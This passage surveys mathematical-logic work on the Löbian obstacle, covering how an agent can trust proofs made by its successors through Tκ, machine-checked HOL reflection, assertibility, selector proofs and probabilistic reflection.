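The drawback is that an agent reasoning in one theory can trust the next theory only about statements that something never happens. This is enough if the goal is to avoid something. Fallenstein's example is not destroying the world, provided that a limited calculation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time.

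Unlike T+n, this sequence does not keep losing strength. Logicians can measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and the ordinals in this sequence never increase from one theory to the next. Because ordinals can't decrease forever, they are all equal from some point on. An agent that starts there can have any number of successors of the same measured strength. But PA cannot prove the general statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. If it could, the theories would be inconsistent, as in the simplest version.

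Stronger guarantees cannot always pass down an endless chain, even when they fall short of full soundness. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the known result that no computably listed sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories can have each prove the 2-consistency of the next. (2-consistency excludes some false theorems that ordinary consistency allows.)

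### Whether T–n achieves coherent quantified belief

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed that the theories T–n achieve coherent quantified belief, which is the step from "I have a proof of φ(n) for each n" to "for all n, φ(n)". Later in 2013, Weaver showed that M could not take this step, and the same argument applies directly to T–0.

Like M, T–0 can show that, for each number n, it has a proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T–0. If it had coherent quantified belief, it would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

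So the claim is false as it stands, but a version of it holds for T–0 when the proofs belong to the next theory. If T–0 proves "for all n, T–1 proves φ(n)", then it proves "for all n, φ(n)", because it trusts T–1.

This version is still useful. PA proves that, for every starting number, it has a proof that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. T–1 contains PA, so T–0 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 by trusting T–1. T–1 can prove the same by trusting T–2, and so on for every theory in the sequence. An agent with T–0 and a successor with T–1000 can therefore both build the machine that runs through Goodstein sequences, whereas the successor with PA could not.

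### One theory with an unknown number

Fallenstein's repair, parametric polymorphism, allows the parent and the successor to reason in exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to the language of PA. κ stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which. (Programmers use the term "parametric polymorphism" for code that works with many types of data. Here, one theory works for many values of κ.) The theory, Tκ, consists of PA and the following axiom for every φ:

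if κ > 0 and φ is provable in Tκ, then φ with κ lowered by 1.

For example, if κ is above 0 and Tκ proves "the pump runs for κ minutes", the axiom lets an agent infer that the pump runs for κ – 1 minutes.

Unlike the theories T–n, Tκ is true of the ordinary numbers, whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails, and the other axioms are those of PA. So all theorems of Tκ are true when κ is 0. Now suppose they are all true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. The new axioms then mean that any provable φ is true with n in place of κ, which is what we supposed. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and the theorems are too.

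Tκ avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem because it can't prove κ > 0. If φ doesn't mention κ, lowering κ leaves φ unchanged, so Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ". If it also proved κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency. But all its theorems are true when κ is 0, so κ > 0 is not one of them.

Suppose that a series of controllers, B1, B2, B3 and so on, uses Tκ to operate two valves that must never be open together. A controller may perform an action only after proving in Tκ that the action keeps the valves safe for κ minutes from that moment. If it finds no proof, it leaves both valves shut. B1 is considering whether to install B2. The installation takes one minute, and the valves stay shut throughout.

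If κ is 0, B1 has nothing to show. If κ is above 0, it can reason as follows.

1. B2 will perform an action b only if Tκ proves "b keeps the valves safe for κ minutes".
2. By the axiom, b keeps the valves safe for κ – 1 minutes.
3. The valves are also safe during the minute it takes to install B2.
4. So installing B2 keeps the valves safe for 1 + (κ – 1) = κ minutes.

This satisfies the criterion, so B1 may install B2. B2 can reason about B3 in the same way, with the same theory and criterion, and the chain can continue indefinitely.

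Suppose κ is 3. B1's guarantee covers three minutes and depends on B2's guarantee for two minutes. That depends on B3's guarantee for one minute, which depends on B4's guarantee for zero minutes, which needs no support. If κ were three million, there would be more steps. Since the theorems of Tκ hold for every value of κ, the valves are safe for any number of minutes, so they are never open together.

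Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless find the implied state of mind odd. B1's designer wants the valves to be safe for as long as the plant runs. B1 can prove only that they will be safe for κ minutes, where κ doesn't measure anything in the plant and B1 can't prove that it is greater than 0. Someone outside the system can show by induction that κ can take any value. B1 can't, because a proof in Tκ that its theorems hold for every κ would also prove that Tκ is consistent. B1 is like a person who trusts her own judgement for some number of further decisions, but doesn't know how many and can't rule out zero.

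The repair also suits some goals better than others. Safety for κ minutes fits because each generation covers one minute itself and leaves κ – 1 to the next. A goal such as "the machine eventually switches off" can't be divided into minutes this way. Suppose each machine had to prove that its action achieves this goal if κ is above 0. The parent could infer from its successor's proof only that the goal will be achieved if κ is above 1. This is weaker than what the parent must prove, and the threshold for κ would rise by 1 with every generation.

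Weaver's proof also applies to Tκ, so Tκ in its plain form doesn't achieve coherent quantified belief. If Tκ proves that it has a proof of φ(n) for every n, and φ doesn't mention κ, then it can prove only the conditional statement "if κ > 0, then for all n, φ(n)".

Weaver calls the two constructions clever but says they have a nonstandard flavour, which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. The theories T–n are literally nonstandard, as they have only nonstandard models. The description is less fair to Tκ, which proves nothing false about the ordinary numbers. Its peculiarity is that its users have to express their goals in terms of κ.

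### A version that a computer can check

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related idea in the proof assistant HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs and accepts only valid steps. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as individual objects.

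Their work uses two copies of HOL. The outer copy is the logic that HOL4 uses. The inner copy is a description of the same logic, and its formulas and proofs are objects that one can reason about in the outer copy, much as one can reason about proofs in PA through their code numbers. Given a proposition φ and an assumption about very large sets, the software produces the outer HOL theorem "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

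The theorem has two parts. The first is a soundness theorem, which means that everything inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof of this in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. For the second part, the software takes φ apart, symbol by symbol, and proves that each piece has the same meaning in one particular model as in outer HOL. For example, if inner HOL proves that no number is followed by 0, this is true in the model by the first part, so it is true in outer HOL by the second. The programming took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

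HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. A collection of this size can serve as a complete universe of sets. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had already shown that a model of set theory within HOL yields a model of HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar derive the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

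So far, this only lets an agent using T+1 trust proofs in T. If its outer logic assumes one inaccessible cardinal, the agent can trust proofs that assume none, but not proofs that also assume one. In general, it must assume t + 1 such cardinals to trust proofs that assume t, so the number still falls each time one agent trusts the next.

Model polymorphism, which Fallenstein and Kumar take from *Vingean Reflection*, avoids the countdown by giving t a second job, much like that of κ. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of the following statement:

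for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The software proves, in outer HOL, that if this statement has such a proof, then Safe(t, v) holds for every t for which there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals. Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal, and installing v uses up one update. If every version that the first system can install is safe for t updates, the first system is safe for t + 1. So the first system is safe for t + 1 updates if there are t + 1 cardinals, and with 0 cardinals someone only has to verify its behaviour before any update. The first system therefore meets the same condition it requires its successors to meet. For example, it needs three cardinals to cover three updates, and the version it installs needs two cardinals for the remaining two updates.

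Because the condition is the same for every version, an update may change the replacement mechanism itself, including the program that checks proofs. A designer who forbade such changes would have to verify the mechanism only once and would not need the hierarchy of cardinals.

Guaranteeing safety for any number of updates requires assuming that for every t there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. It is more than enough to assume that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Fallenstein and Kumar note that set theorists often make this assumption. It does not lead to the kind of false theorem that T–0 proves, but someone who doubts that such large sets exist will not consider the guarantee complete.

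The implementation shows that a proof assistant can verify the crucial step from "the new version has a proof of safety" to "the new version is safe", and that this step can be repeated. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build an operating system that replaces itself, which they left to future work. Each new version of such a system would still need a formal proof of its own safety, which the implementation does not supply.

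### Later machine-checked work

Others have since verified more of the parts that such a system would need. Kumar's dissertation produces a verified theorem prover for higher-order logic using a verified compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and has been proved to do so correctly. Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, also works on proving that tools for computer-aided mathematics are correct. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, Sewell, Myreen and colleagues extend a verified compiler so that a running program can accept and execute new code, as a self-rewriting program would have to do.

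Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a system in which programs change the rules under which they run. The system is a tower of interpreters (programs that execute other programs), where each level holds the rules for running the level below. A program can propose a change to those rules. A gate admits the change only if it comes with a formal proof, which the small core of the proof assistant Lean checks. The proposal may come from a person, a search procedure or a language model, and as with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's suggester, nobody has to trust the source.

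The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, meaning it may add new behaviour but must preserve what the old rules already did. For example, the gate accepts a change that lets a program use a number as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6, so no proof of conservative extension exists.

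An older theorem prover, Milawa, applied a similar test to its own proof checker. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe it, Milawa accepts a new checker if given a proof that everything the new checker can prove was already provable with the old one. This only compares the two checkers, so Milawa never has to prove that its theorems are true. But the test excludes any new checker that proves more than the old one, even if everything it proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could allow such a checker by requiring a proof that it is sound.

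In Amin's tower, a program can also change the test that a gate applies, but only through the gate one level up. The levels therefore form a hierarchy like T+n. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

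## The view that an agent should claim less than truth

Herreshoff and Fallenstein looked for theories in which an agent could still infer something true from the existence of a proof. Others have asked whether the agent needs to claim that much. It might claim something weaker than truth for its conclusions, or reason in a weaker logic, and still know enough to act.

A good test is the case where M has proved "φ or □φ" but has proved neither φ nor □φ. M could act if it had proved either one, but it can't act on the disjunction alone. Weaver calls this the problem of disjunctive trust. Letting M also act on □□φ, □□□φ and so on doesn't help, since M may be unable to prove any of these either.

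Two natural remedies fail. The first is for M to ignore the provability symbol when deciding what to do, so that "φ or □φ" becomes "φ or φ". This can turn a theorem into a falsehood. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", and deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The second is for the designer to give M a truth predicate, so that it can argue that φ is either true or provable and therefore true. A truth predicate that covers its own language leads to contradictions, and one that covers only M's old language does not cover proofs that use the new predicate.

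### A weaker word than "true"

Weaver's solution uses the notion of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification, or warrant, for asserting it. In mathematics a warrant is a conclusive argument, which need not belong to any particular formal system. Let Wφ mean "φ is assertible". Weaver gives W these axioms:

1. W(φ or ψ) if and only if Wφ or Wψ.
2. W(φ and ψ) if and only if Wφ and Wψ.
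3. If Wφ(n) for some n, then W(for some n, φ(n)).
4. W(for all n, φ(n)) if and only if, for all n, Wφ(n).
5. If W(φ → ψ), then Wφ → Wψ.
6. φ → Wφ. (Weaver calls this capture.)

Weaver reads Capture constructively, to mean that anyone who has a proof of φ can recognise it as a proof, and so can show that φ is assertible. On this reading, Capture does not mean that every truth has a proof, which would be an odd axiom.

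This reading is paired with intuitionistic logic, which does not have "φ or not φ" as a general law. Weaver keeps the law for ordinary arithmetic but not for sentences containing W, because proofs might refer to one another so that each is valid only if another is. In that case, "φ is assertible" may not have a definite truth value.

He also leaves out the converse of capture, Wφ → φ, which he calls release. Release is circular, although it seems obvious that an assertible sentence is true. Assuming release means assuming that every proof has a true conclusion, including proofs that use release.

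The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows why both omissions matter. Call it L, so that L is equivalent to ¬WL.

1. Suppose L. Then ¬WL. But capture gives WL, a contradiction. So ¬L.
2. By capture, W(¬L).
3. By axiom 5, if WL, then W(0 = 1).

The argument stops there without a contradiction. If we assumed release, WL would imply L. Line 1 refutes L, so ¬WL would follow. But ¬WL is equivalent to L, so both L and ¬L would be provable. If we assumed "WL or ¬WL", W(0 = 1) would follow, because WL leads to it by line 3 and ¬WL is already contradictory.

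### A theory that affirms its own theorems

Weaver starts with a theory T that contains PA and adds the predicate W, axioms for W, and induction for the larger language. He then adds the jump axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. Capture already lets us prove that each individual axiom is assertible, but there are infinitely many axioms, and no proof can go through them all.

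Call the result TW, and let □ now stand for provability in TW. TW can prove that all its theorems are assertible:

1. Every axiom other than the jump axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible, by capture.
3. If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, so is ψ, by axiom 5. (For general statements, the argument also uses axiom 4.)
4. So, by induction on the length of a proof, every line of every proof is assertible.

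TW therefore proves the single statement "for every φ, if □φ, then Wφ". It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like M, it can show for each number n that it has a proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these claims is then assertible, and by axiom 4 so is the general claim. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because TW still doesn't prove that it is consistent.

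M also needs a rule for action. Weaver's box rule is that whenever φ licenses an action, Wφ licenses it too. Under this rule, "φ or □φ" is enough to license the action, since φ gives Wφ by capture and □φ gives Wφ by the theorem above. A report from M's assistant is enough for the same reason. If M knows that it can prove φ(n) for every n, it may act as if it had proved "for all n, φ(n)". The rule avoids the error that came from deleting provability symbols, because W(φ → ψ) cannot be derived in TW from "if Wφ, then Wψ".

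Weaver proves that if T is sound, TW never proves Wφ for a false arithmetical sentence φ, so the box rule never lets M act on a false arithmetical condition. Consistency alone is not enough. Suppose T is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Then TW proves □(0 = 1), and so W(0 = 1). Since anything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is assertible, and M may take any action.

### Whether assertibility closes the gap

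The box rule is less arbitrary than a list of special permissions because one rule covers every case in which M was stuck. But it gives M no explanation of why an assertible condition is a good reason to act. Weaver points out that W's axioms can all hold in a model where every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. The assurance comes from his proof that TW is safe, but that proof assumes that T is sound, which M cannot prove.

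M's position is worse than ignorance, because M can refute what it would most like to know about assertibility, namely that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Suppose that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Then, by line 3 of the argument about L, L is not assertible either. But that is equivalent to L, which line 1 refutes. So TW proves that the supposition is false. In intuitionistic logic, this falls short of proving W(0 = 1).

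Assertibility is also more idealised than the word "warrant" suggests. Since TW keeps "φ or not φ" for arithmetic, capture implies that either Goldbach's conjecture or its negation is assertible, although nobody has proved either. So the box rule works as an instruction from a designer who already trusts T. The designer, rather than M, supplies the missing step, which now goes from "assertible" to "true" instead of from "provable" to "true".

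Weaver acknowledges that delegation is even harder, because the parent must approve every judgement its successor might make. He suggests avoiding this by letting the successor think but not act. If it must act, he proposes a series of agents M1, M2, M3 and so on, with numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 more than the next. An agent may act if it proves that the action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible to the degree given by its number. For example, WWφ means that φ is assertible to degree 2.

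M1 knows that M2 will act only on a proof that the goal is assertible to degree κ₂. Whatever M2 proves is assertible, which adds one more W. The goal is therefore assertible to degree κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, so M1 may activate M2. Three agents could have the degrees 3, 2 and 1. An endless series of agents can't have ordinary whole numbers as degrees, because those can't decrease forever. Weaver accepts that this solution is nonstandard, and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

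### Knowing without knowing that one knows

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) keeps the claim that knowledge is true and restricts what an agent can say about its own knowledge. He works in modal logic, where Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists use such logics to model rational agents.

Löb's proof works for knowledge (K) or belief (B) as well as for provability if the agent can form self-referential sentences and meets three conditions, which correspond to the derivability conditions. The agent accepts every theorem of the logic, it accepts what follows from other things it accepts, and it has positive introspection, meaning that if it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ, and likewise for belief. Three standard logics collapse under these assumptions.

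- S4, a logic of knowledge, has positive introspection and the truth axiom Kφ → φ. The agent knows every instance of this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it knows every φ, including 0 = 1.
- S5, the most common logic of knowledge, has the truth axiom and negative introspection: if the agent does not know φ, it knows that it doesn't. Together these imply positive introspection, so S5 collapses in the same way.
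- KD45, a logic of belief, has no truth axiom, but it has both kinds of introspection and requires beliefs to be consistent. So ¬B(0 = 1) is a theorem, which is equivalent to B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the requirement.

Ahrenbach offers two replacement logics. Both keep the truth axiom for knowledge, the consistency of beliefs and the principle that an agent believes what it knows, but they drop positive and negative introspection for both knowledge and belief. Instead, each logic adds a weak link between knowledge and belief. In the first, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second has a weaker condition, that an agent that believes φ does not know that it fails to know φ. A clerk who believes that an invoice is genuine can then be unsure whether he knows it. Ahrenbach rejects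 the stronger principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, because this would bring back positive introspection.

These changes block Löb's proof, but they don't make the logics safe for the self-referential agents Ahrenbach has in mind. Halbach's shorter argument against the whole soundness schema still applies, because it doesn't use introspection. Let G be equivalent to "the agent does not know G". The truth axiom implies that the agent cannot know G, so G is a theorem. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows G, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach counts a logic as safe if it lacks one of the conditions for Löb's theorem, but this test is too weak when the logic includes the truth axiom. His logic of belief avoids the contradiction because it lacks that axiom. But without the axiom, the agent cannot say that its beliefs are true, and it needed to say this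 about a successor's beliefs.

### An arithmetic too weak for Gödel's argument

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard studied theories just below that limit, which can prove their own consistency.

His theories take subtraction and division as their basic operations, so they express 3 × 4 = 12 as 12 ÷ 4 = 3. They can check any such calculation, but they can't prove that multiplication always has a result, meaning that for every x and y there is a z with z ÷ y = x. Without this, they can't prove the existence of the very large numbers needed to code proofs about proofs, so Gödel's argument doesn't apply to them.

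Willard can then add an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, but Willard showed that his weaker theories remain consistent.

How much these theories can affirm about their own consistency depends on what counts as a proof. A theory that proves that every two numbers have a sum can affirm that no cut-free proof leads to a contradiction. A cut-free proof uses no lemmas, which are intermediate results proved once and then relied on. To affirm the same about ordinary proofs, the theory must also give up the claim that every two numbers have a sum. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) stresses that cut-free consistency behaves differently from ordinary consistency, and that some theories can prove a restricted form of their own cut-free consistency.

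Willard's theories would severely limit an agent. A1 could approve a simple assistant that multiplied two numbers before writing them into registers, but an agent with one of these theories could not even prove that the multiplication always gives an answer. If the theory's consistency statement covered only cut-free proofs, the agent would have no assurance about a successor that used lemmas, and any practical reasoner uses them. Consistency is also only one instance of the soundness schema, and A1 needed many. The theory's one-line proof of its own consistency gives no evidence, because it only cites an axiom that an inconsistent theory could also contain.

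### Consistency as a series of statements

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Sergei Artemov keeps all of PA and reconsiders what a proof of consistency has to prove. He argues that PA does prove its own consistency if we understand consistency as David Hilbert did. Hilbert asked for an operation that takes any given derivation and shows that it contains no contradiction, and for a proof that the operation always succeeds.

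Let C(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Gödel's theorem is about the single sentence "for all n, C(n)", which PA cannot prove. Artemov takes consistency to be the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. A selector proof of a series consists of a program s, the selector, and a proof that s works. For consistency, his result is that PA proves this sentence:

for every n, s(n) codes a proof in PA of C(n).

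The selector s uses partial definitions of truth. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but for each level of complexity it can define truth for the sentences up to that level. Given a derivation, s finds a level high enough to cover every formula in it. It then constructs a PA proof that every line of the derivation is true by that level's definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 is not one of the lines. Since each derivation gets its own definition of truth, no single definition has to cover them all.

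Artemov has two reasons for preferring the series. First, "For all n, C(n)" also covers the extra elements of PA's nonstandard models, which don't code any real derivation, so he thinks the sentence is stronger than consistency. Second, mathematicians already use selector proofs. For example, the principle of complete induction is an infinite series of statements, one for each formula, and textbooks prove it with a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of its instance. Someone who rejected selector proofs would have to say that PA does not prove complete induction.

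When Artemov first presented the idea, logicians debated it on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. In *Provability of Consistency*, Heck (2019) objected that Artemov had only a proof schema, because PA has no single truth predicate for every level. *Forward*, another contribution, accepts the approach as tenable but not new, and adds that many people hesitate to regard an infinite family of elementary proofs as an elementary proof. Artemov's later paper partly answers this criticism, since the selector and its verification are both finite, and PA carries out the verification.

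A more serious problem is that the formal result is too easy to obtain. M's argument about its own axioms, applied to PA, already yields a selector that PA can verify. This program proves C(n) by calculation if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction, and derives C(n) from the contradiction if it does. Artemov describes this program himself but denies that it proves consistency, because in the second case its proof is fake. He requires the selector to come from a genuine informal argument.

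That requirement calls for a judgement that no formal test can make. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replies that the usual view needs a similar judgement, since logicians have to set aside contrived consistency sentences that PA can prove. This is a fair reply about what the word "consistency" means, but it doesn't make the formal result more informative.

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that a theory T has a selector proof of the series F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then for all n, F(n)". Here F(n) is a statement that a finite calculation can settle for each n. If F(n) is the statement that n does not code a contradiction in T, the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". This is a tautology, so any such theory has a selector proof of its own consistency, whether or not it deserves trust.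 Artemov grants that the value of his proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

### Whether a selector proof would help an agent act

Artemov suggests that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. Suppose M may press a button only after proving that two valves are never open together, and let F(n) mean that they are not both open at second n. A selector proof doesn't give M the sentence "for all n, F(n)", so M still may not press the button under its existing rules. Artemov himself stresses that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

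M's designer could add a rule that a selector proof of a claim is enough for M to act on it. By Gadsby's theorem, M could then act on any claim of this kind that follows from the consistency of T. The rule is safe if T is consistent, and it covers the case where M can prove F(n) for each n but not for all n. Like the box rule, it depends on the designer's trust in T.

It also allows one step of delegation. Suppose A1 has the relaxed rule and A0 may act only on an ordinary proof that the valves will never be open together. If A0 had such a proof but both valves were open at, say, second 500, a calculation would show this, and T would prove a contradiction. So A0's actions are safe if T is consistent. A1 can prove this conditional, which is all its relaxed rule requires.

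But if A0 has the relaxed rule too, its proofs establish only that an action is safe if T is consistent. To rule out a mistake, A1 would need to know that T remains consistent when "T is consistent" is added as an axiom, which doesn't follow from T's consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found the same limit in Artemov's approach, showing that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent". An agent with the relaxed rule can therefore approve a stricter successor but not one with the same rule, which brings back the descending hierarchy.

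### Soundness and what the symbols mean

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* holds that an agent never needed to prove its own soundness and recommends that it simply believe its logic is sound. The argument rests on how logical symbols get their meaning. The symbols of a logic L mean nothing until someone connects them with things in the world, through what the post calls a semantic map. Soundness is then a claim about the map, namely that the rules of L lead from sentences that are true under it only to others that are.

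A chess-playing agent that has never heard of castling may follow every rule of its logic and still be wrong about what can happen on the board. No proof within L could reveal this error. The post compares this to the problem of induction, David Hume's point that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the world. Every reasoner, including a person, has to assume that its reasoning fits its surroundings. The post concludes that the agent should hold this assumption outside L, with less than certainty, and revise it when experience goes against it.

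A commenter asked what such an agent would do differently. The post's author replied that its reasoning would not change. When pressed, the author proposed that both parent and successor have the larger logic L′, consisting of L and the belief that L is sound, but accept only proofs in L. The commenter objected that a belief that leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged is just a "talisman" the agent carries in its pocket. The commenter added that if the parent must also justify building the successor by a proof in L, it faces the same obstacle as before, and that if only the successor is restricted to L, the parent has built something weaker than itself.

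The author answered that people trust their own reasoning, so a definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself must be wrong. To the commenter, trusting an agent meant being willing to hand it critical tasks, which the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft will not do, however trust is defined. The commenter later regretted insisting on this definition, and noted that the draft claims only that Löb's theorem seems at first to be an obstacle. The commenter still did not see how the proposed agent would work.

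The commenter's original question remains the right one, because a correct semantic map would not give A1 the step it lacks. Even if A1 and A0 correctly agree on what "3", "5", "12" and "×" refer to, A1 still has to rule out that A0 will find a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12. Whether such a proof exists depends only on T's axioms and rules, not on what the symbols mean. If A1 can use its belief in T's soundness to rule the proof out, it is reasoning in T+1, and it can't approve a successor that does the same.

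The post's chess example is right, since a player's logic may be perfectly consistent and still leave out castling. Even an agent that could prove its own consistency would have to learn from experience whether its axioms describe its environment correctly.

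## The view that probability removes the obstacle

A1 needed a guarantee that whatever A0 proves is true. People rarely require this much of one another. A patient trusts a surgeon who is nearly always right, and a reasoner with degrees of belief could trust itself and its successors in the same way. It would only need to be nearly right about its own beliefs, and this might be possible even though paradoxes rule out exact self-knowledge.

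### Probability in place of truth

By Tarski's theorem, a language that can describe its own sentences cannot contain a predicate True such that every sentence φ is equivalent to True(φ). Otherwise the diagonal lemma would give a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the usual responses. Most logicians use a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the one below. Others let some sentences be neither true nor false, but this also leaves many harmless sentences about the system undefined, and the language has no predicate to identify them. The draft MIRI was announcing, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces truth with probability.

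Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner gives to a sentence φ. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that the draft requires P to be coherent. Every model of the reasoner's axioms is a complete way things could be. P is coherent if the models can be given weights that add up to 1, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A theorem then has probability 1, a sentence the axioms refute has probability 0, and an undecided sentence may have any probability. The language also contains a symbol for P, so a sentence can be about its own probability.

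The reasoner is certain of φ if P(φ) = 1. Ideally, the reasoner would be certain that P(φ) lies between a and b if and only if it does. No coherent P meets this requirement. Let U be the sentence "U has probability below 1".

1. Suppose P(U) is below 1. Then the reasoner is certain that it is, so it is certain of U, and P(U) = 1. This contradicts the supposition, so P(U) = 1.
2. The reasoner is therefore certain of U, which means it is certain that P(U) is below 1.
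3. By the "only if" half of the requirement, P(U) is below 1, which contradicts line 1.

Christiano and his co-authors keep only the "if" half. Their reflection principle, for all rational numbers a and b, is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then the reasoner is certain that a < P(φ) < b.

Line 3 no longer follows. The reasoner is mistaken about itself, because it is certain that P(U) is below 1 when P(U) is exactly 1. But it is also certain that P(U) is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on, so the mistake is smaller than any positive fraction one can name.

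### A sentence about its own probability

A reasoner might be asked how probable this sentence is: "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%." If it answered 40%, it would be certain that its probability lay between 35% and 45%, and therefore that the sentence was false, so it would change its answer to 0%. If it answered 20%, it would be certain that its probability was below 30%, and therefore that the sentence was true, so it would change its answer to 100%. The only probability left is exactly 30%.

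The reasoner is certain that the sentence's probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, or in any other interval around 30%, but it isn't certain whether that probability is below 30%. Because the sentence is true exactly if its probability is below 30%, the reasoner gives a 30% chance to the probability being a tiny amount below 30% and a 70% chance to it being exactly 30% or a tiny amount above.

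This answer depends on the strict inequalities in the principle. If the principle also covered closed intervals, where the endpoints count, both endpoints could be 30%. The reasoner would then be certain that the probability was exactly 30%, and therefore that the sentence was false. An open interval around 30% always includes numbers above and below 30%, and the principle allows the reasoner to divide its belief between them.

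### Why such a reasoner exists

The remaining step is to show that a single P can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once. Any coherent P can serve as a guess. The guess yields a list of statements of the form "φ has probability between a and b", one for every sentence φ and every interval that contains the guessed probability of φ. A reply to the guess is a coherent P that assigns probability 1 to every statement on the list. Any P that is a reply to itself satisfies the reflection principle.

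For the 30% sentence alone, one can graph the reply against the guess. A guess below 30% gets the reply 100%, and a guess above 30% gets the reply 0%. A guess of exactly 30% allows every reply from 0% to 100%, because the list doesn't determine which side of 30% the probability lies on. The graph runs along the top, drops straight down at 30% and continues along the bottom. It meets the diagonal, where reply equals guess, at 30%. With closed intervals, the vertical piece would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

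An extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for infinitely many sentences. The set of coherent guesses must be closed and bounded in a suitable sense, and must contain every mixture of its members. Each guess must have at least one reply, any mixture of replies to a guess must also be a reply to it, and the graph of guesses and their replies must include all its edge points. Then some guess is among its own replies. The proof doesn't provide a way to find it.

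In a passage that the *Walkthrough* quotes, the draft concludes that Tarski's result comes, in a sense, from demanding perfect precision, and that tolerating an infinitely small error overcomes the underlying paradox. That is fair for single sentences, but the problem returns when the reasoner considers all of its beliefs together.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

Löb's theorem caused A1's difficulty, so the view is right only if the theorem fails for probabilities. Stuart Armstrong examined whether it does in his 2013 LessWrong post *Probabilistic Löb theorem*. A probabilistic version might be that if the reasoner is certain that "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ", it is certain of φ.

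Löb's proof fails at the step from □L to □□L. If □L is read as "L has probability at least 0.9", the step requires the reasoner to be certain that P(L) is at least 0.9 whenever that is true. But if P(L) is exactly 0.9, the reflection principle makes the reasoner certain only that P(L) is above 0.89, above 0.899 and so on.

Building L with a lower threshold does not make up for the loss. Suppose L is equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.89, then φ". The proof then shows that φ holds if L has probability at least 0.9, but to establish L it would have to show that φ holds if L has probability at least 0.89. The same problem arises however close together the two thresholds are.

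A commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether a different proof might succeed, since the failure of one derivation doesn't show that a theorem is false. Someone replied that the existence proof rules this out, because any P of the kind Christiano and his co-authors describe must violate the probabilistic theorem. The 30% sentence is a counterexample. The reasoner is certain that this sentence has a probability below 0.9, so it is also certain of "if the sentence has probability at least 0.9, then it is true", because the "if" part is false, yet the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of only 30%.

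A reasoner with P knows which sentences it doubts, but PA cannot prove that a sentence φ is unprovable in PA, because that proof would also show that PA is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove an instance of its soundness schema by first proving that φ has no proof.

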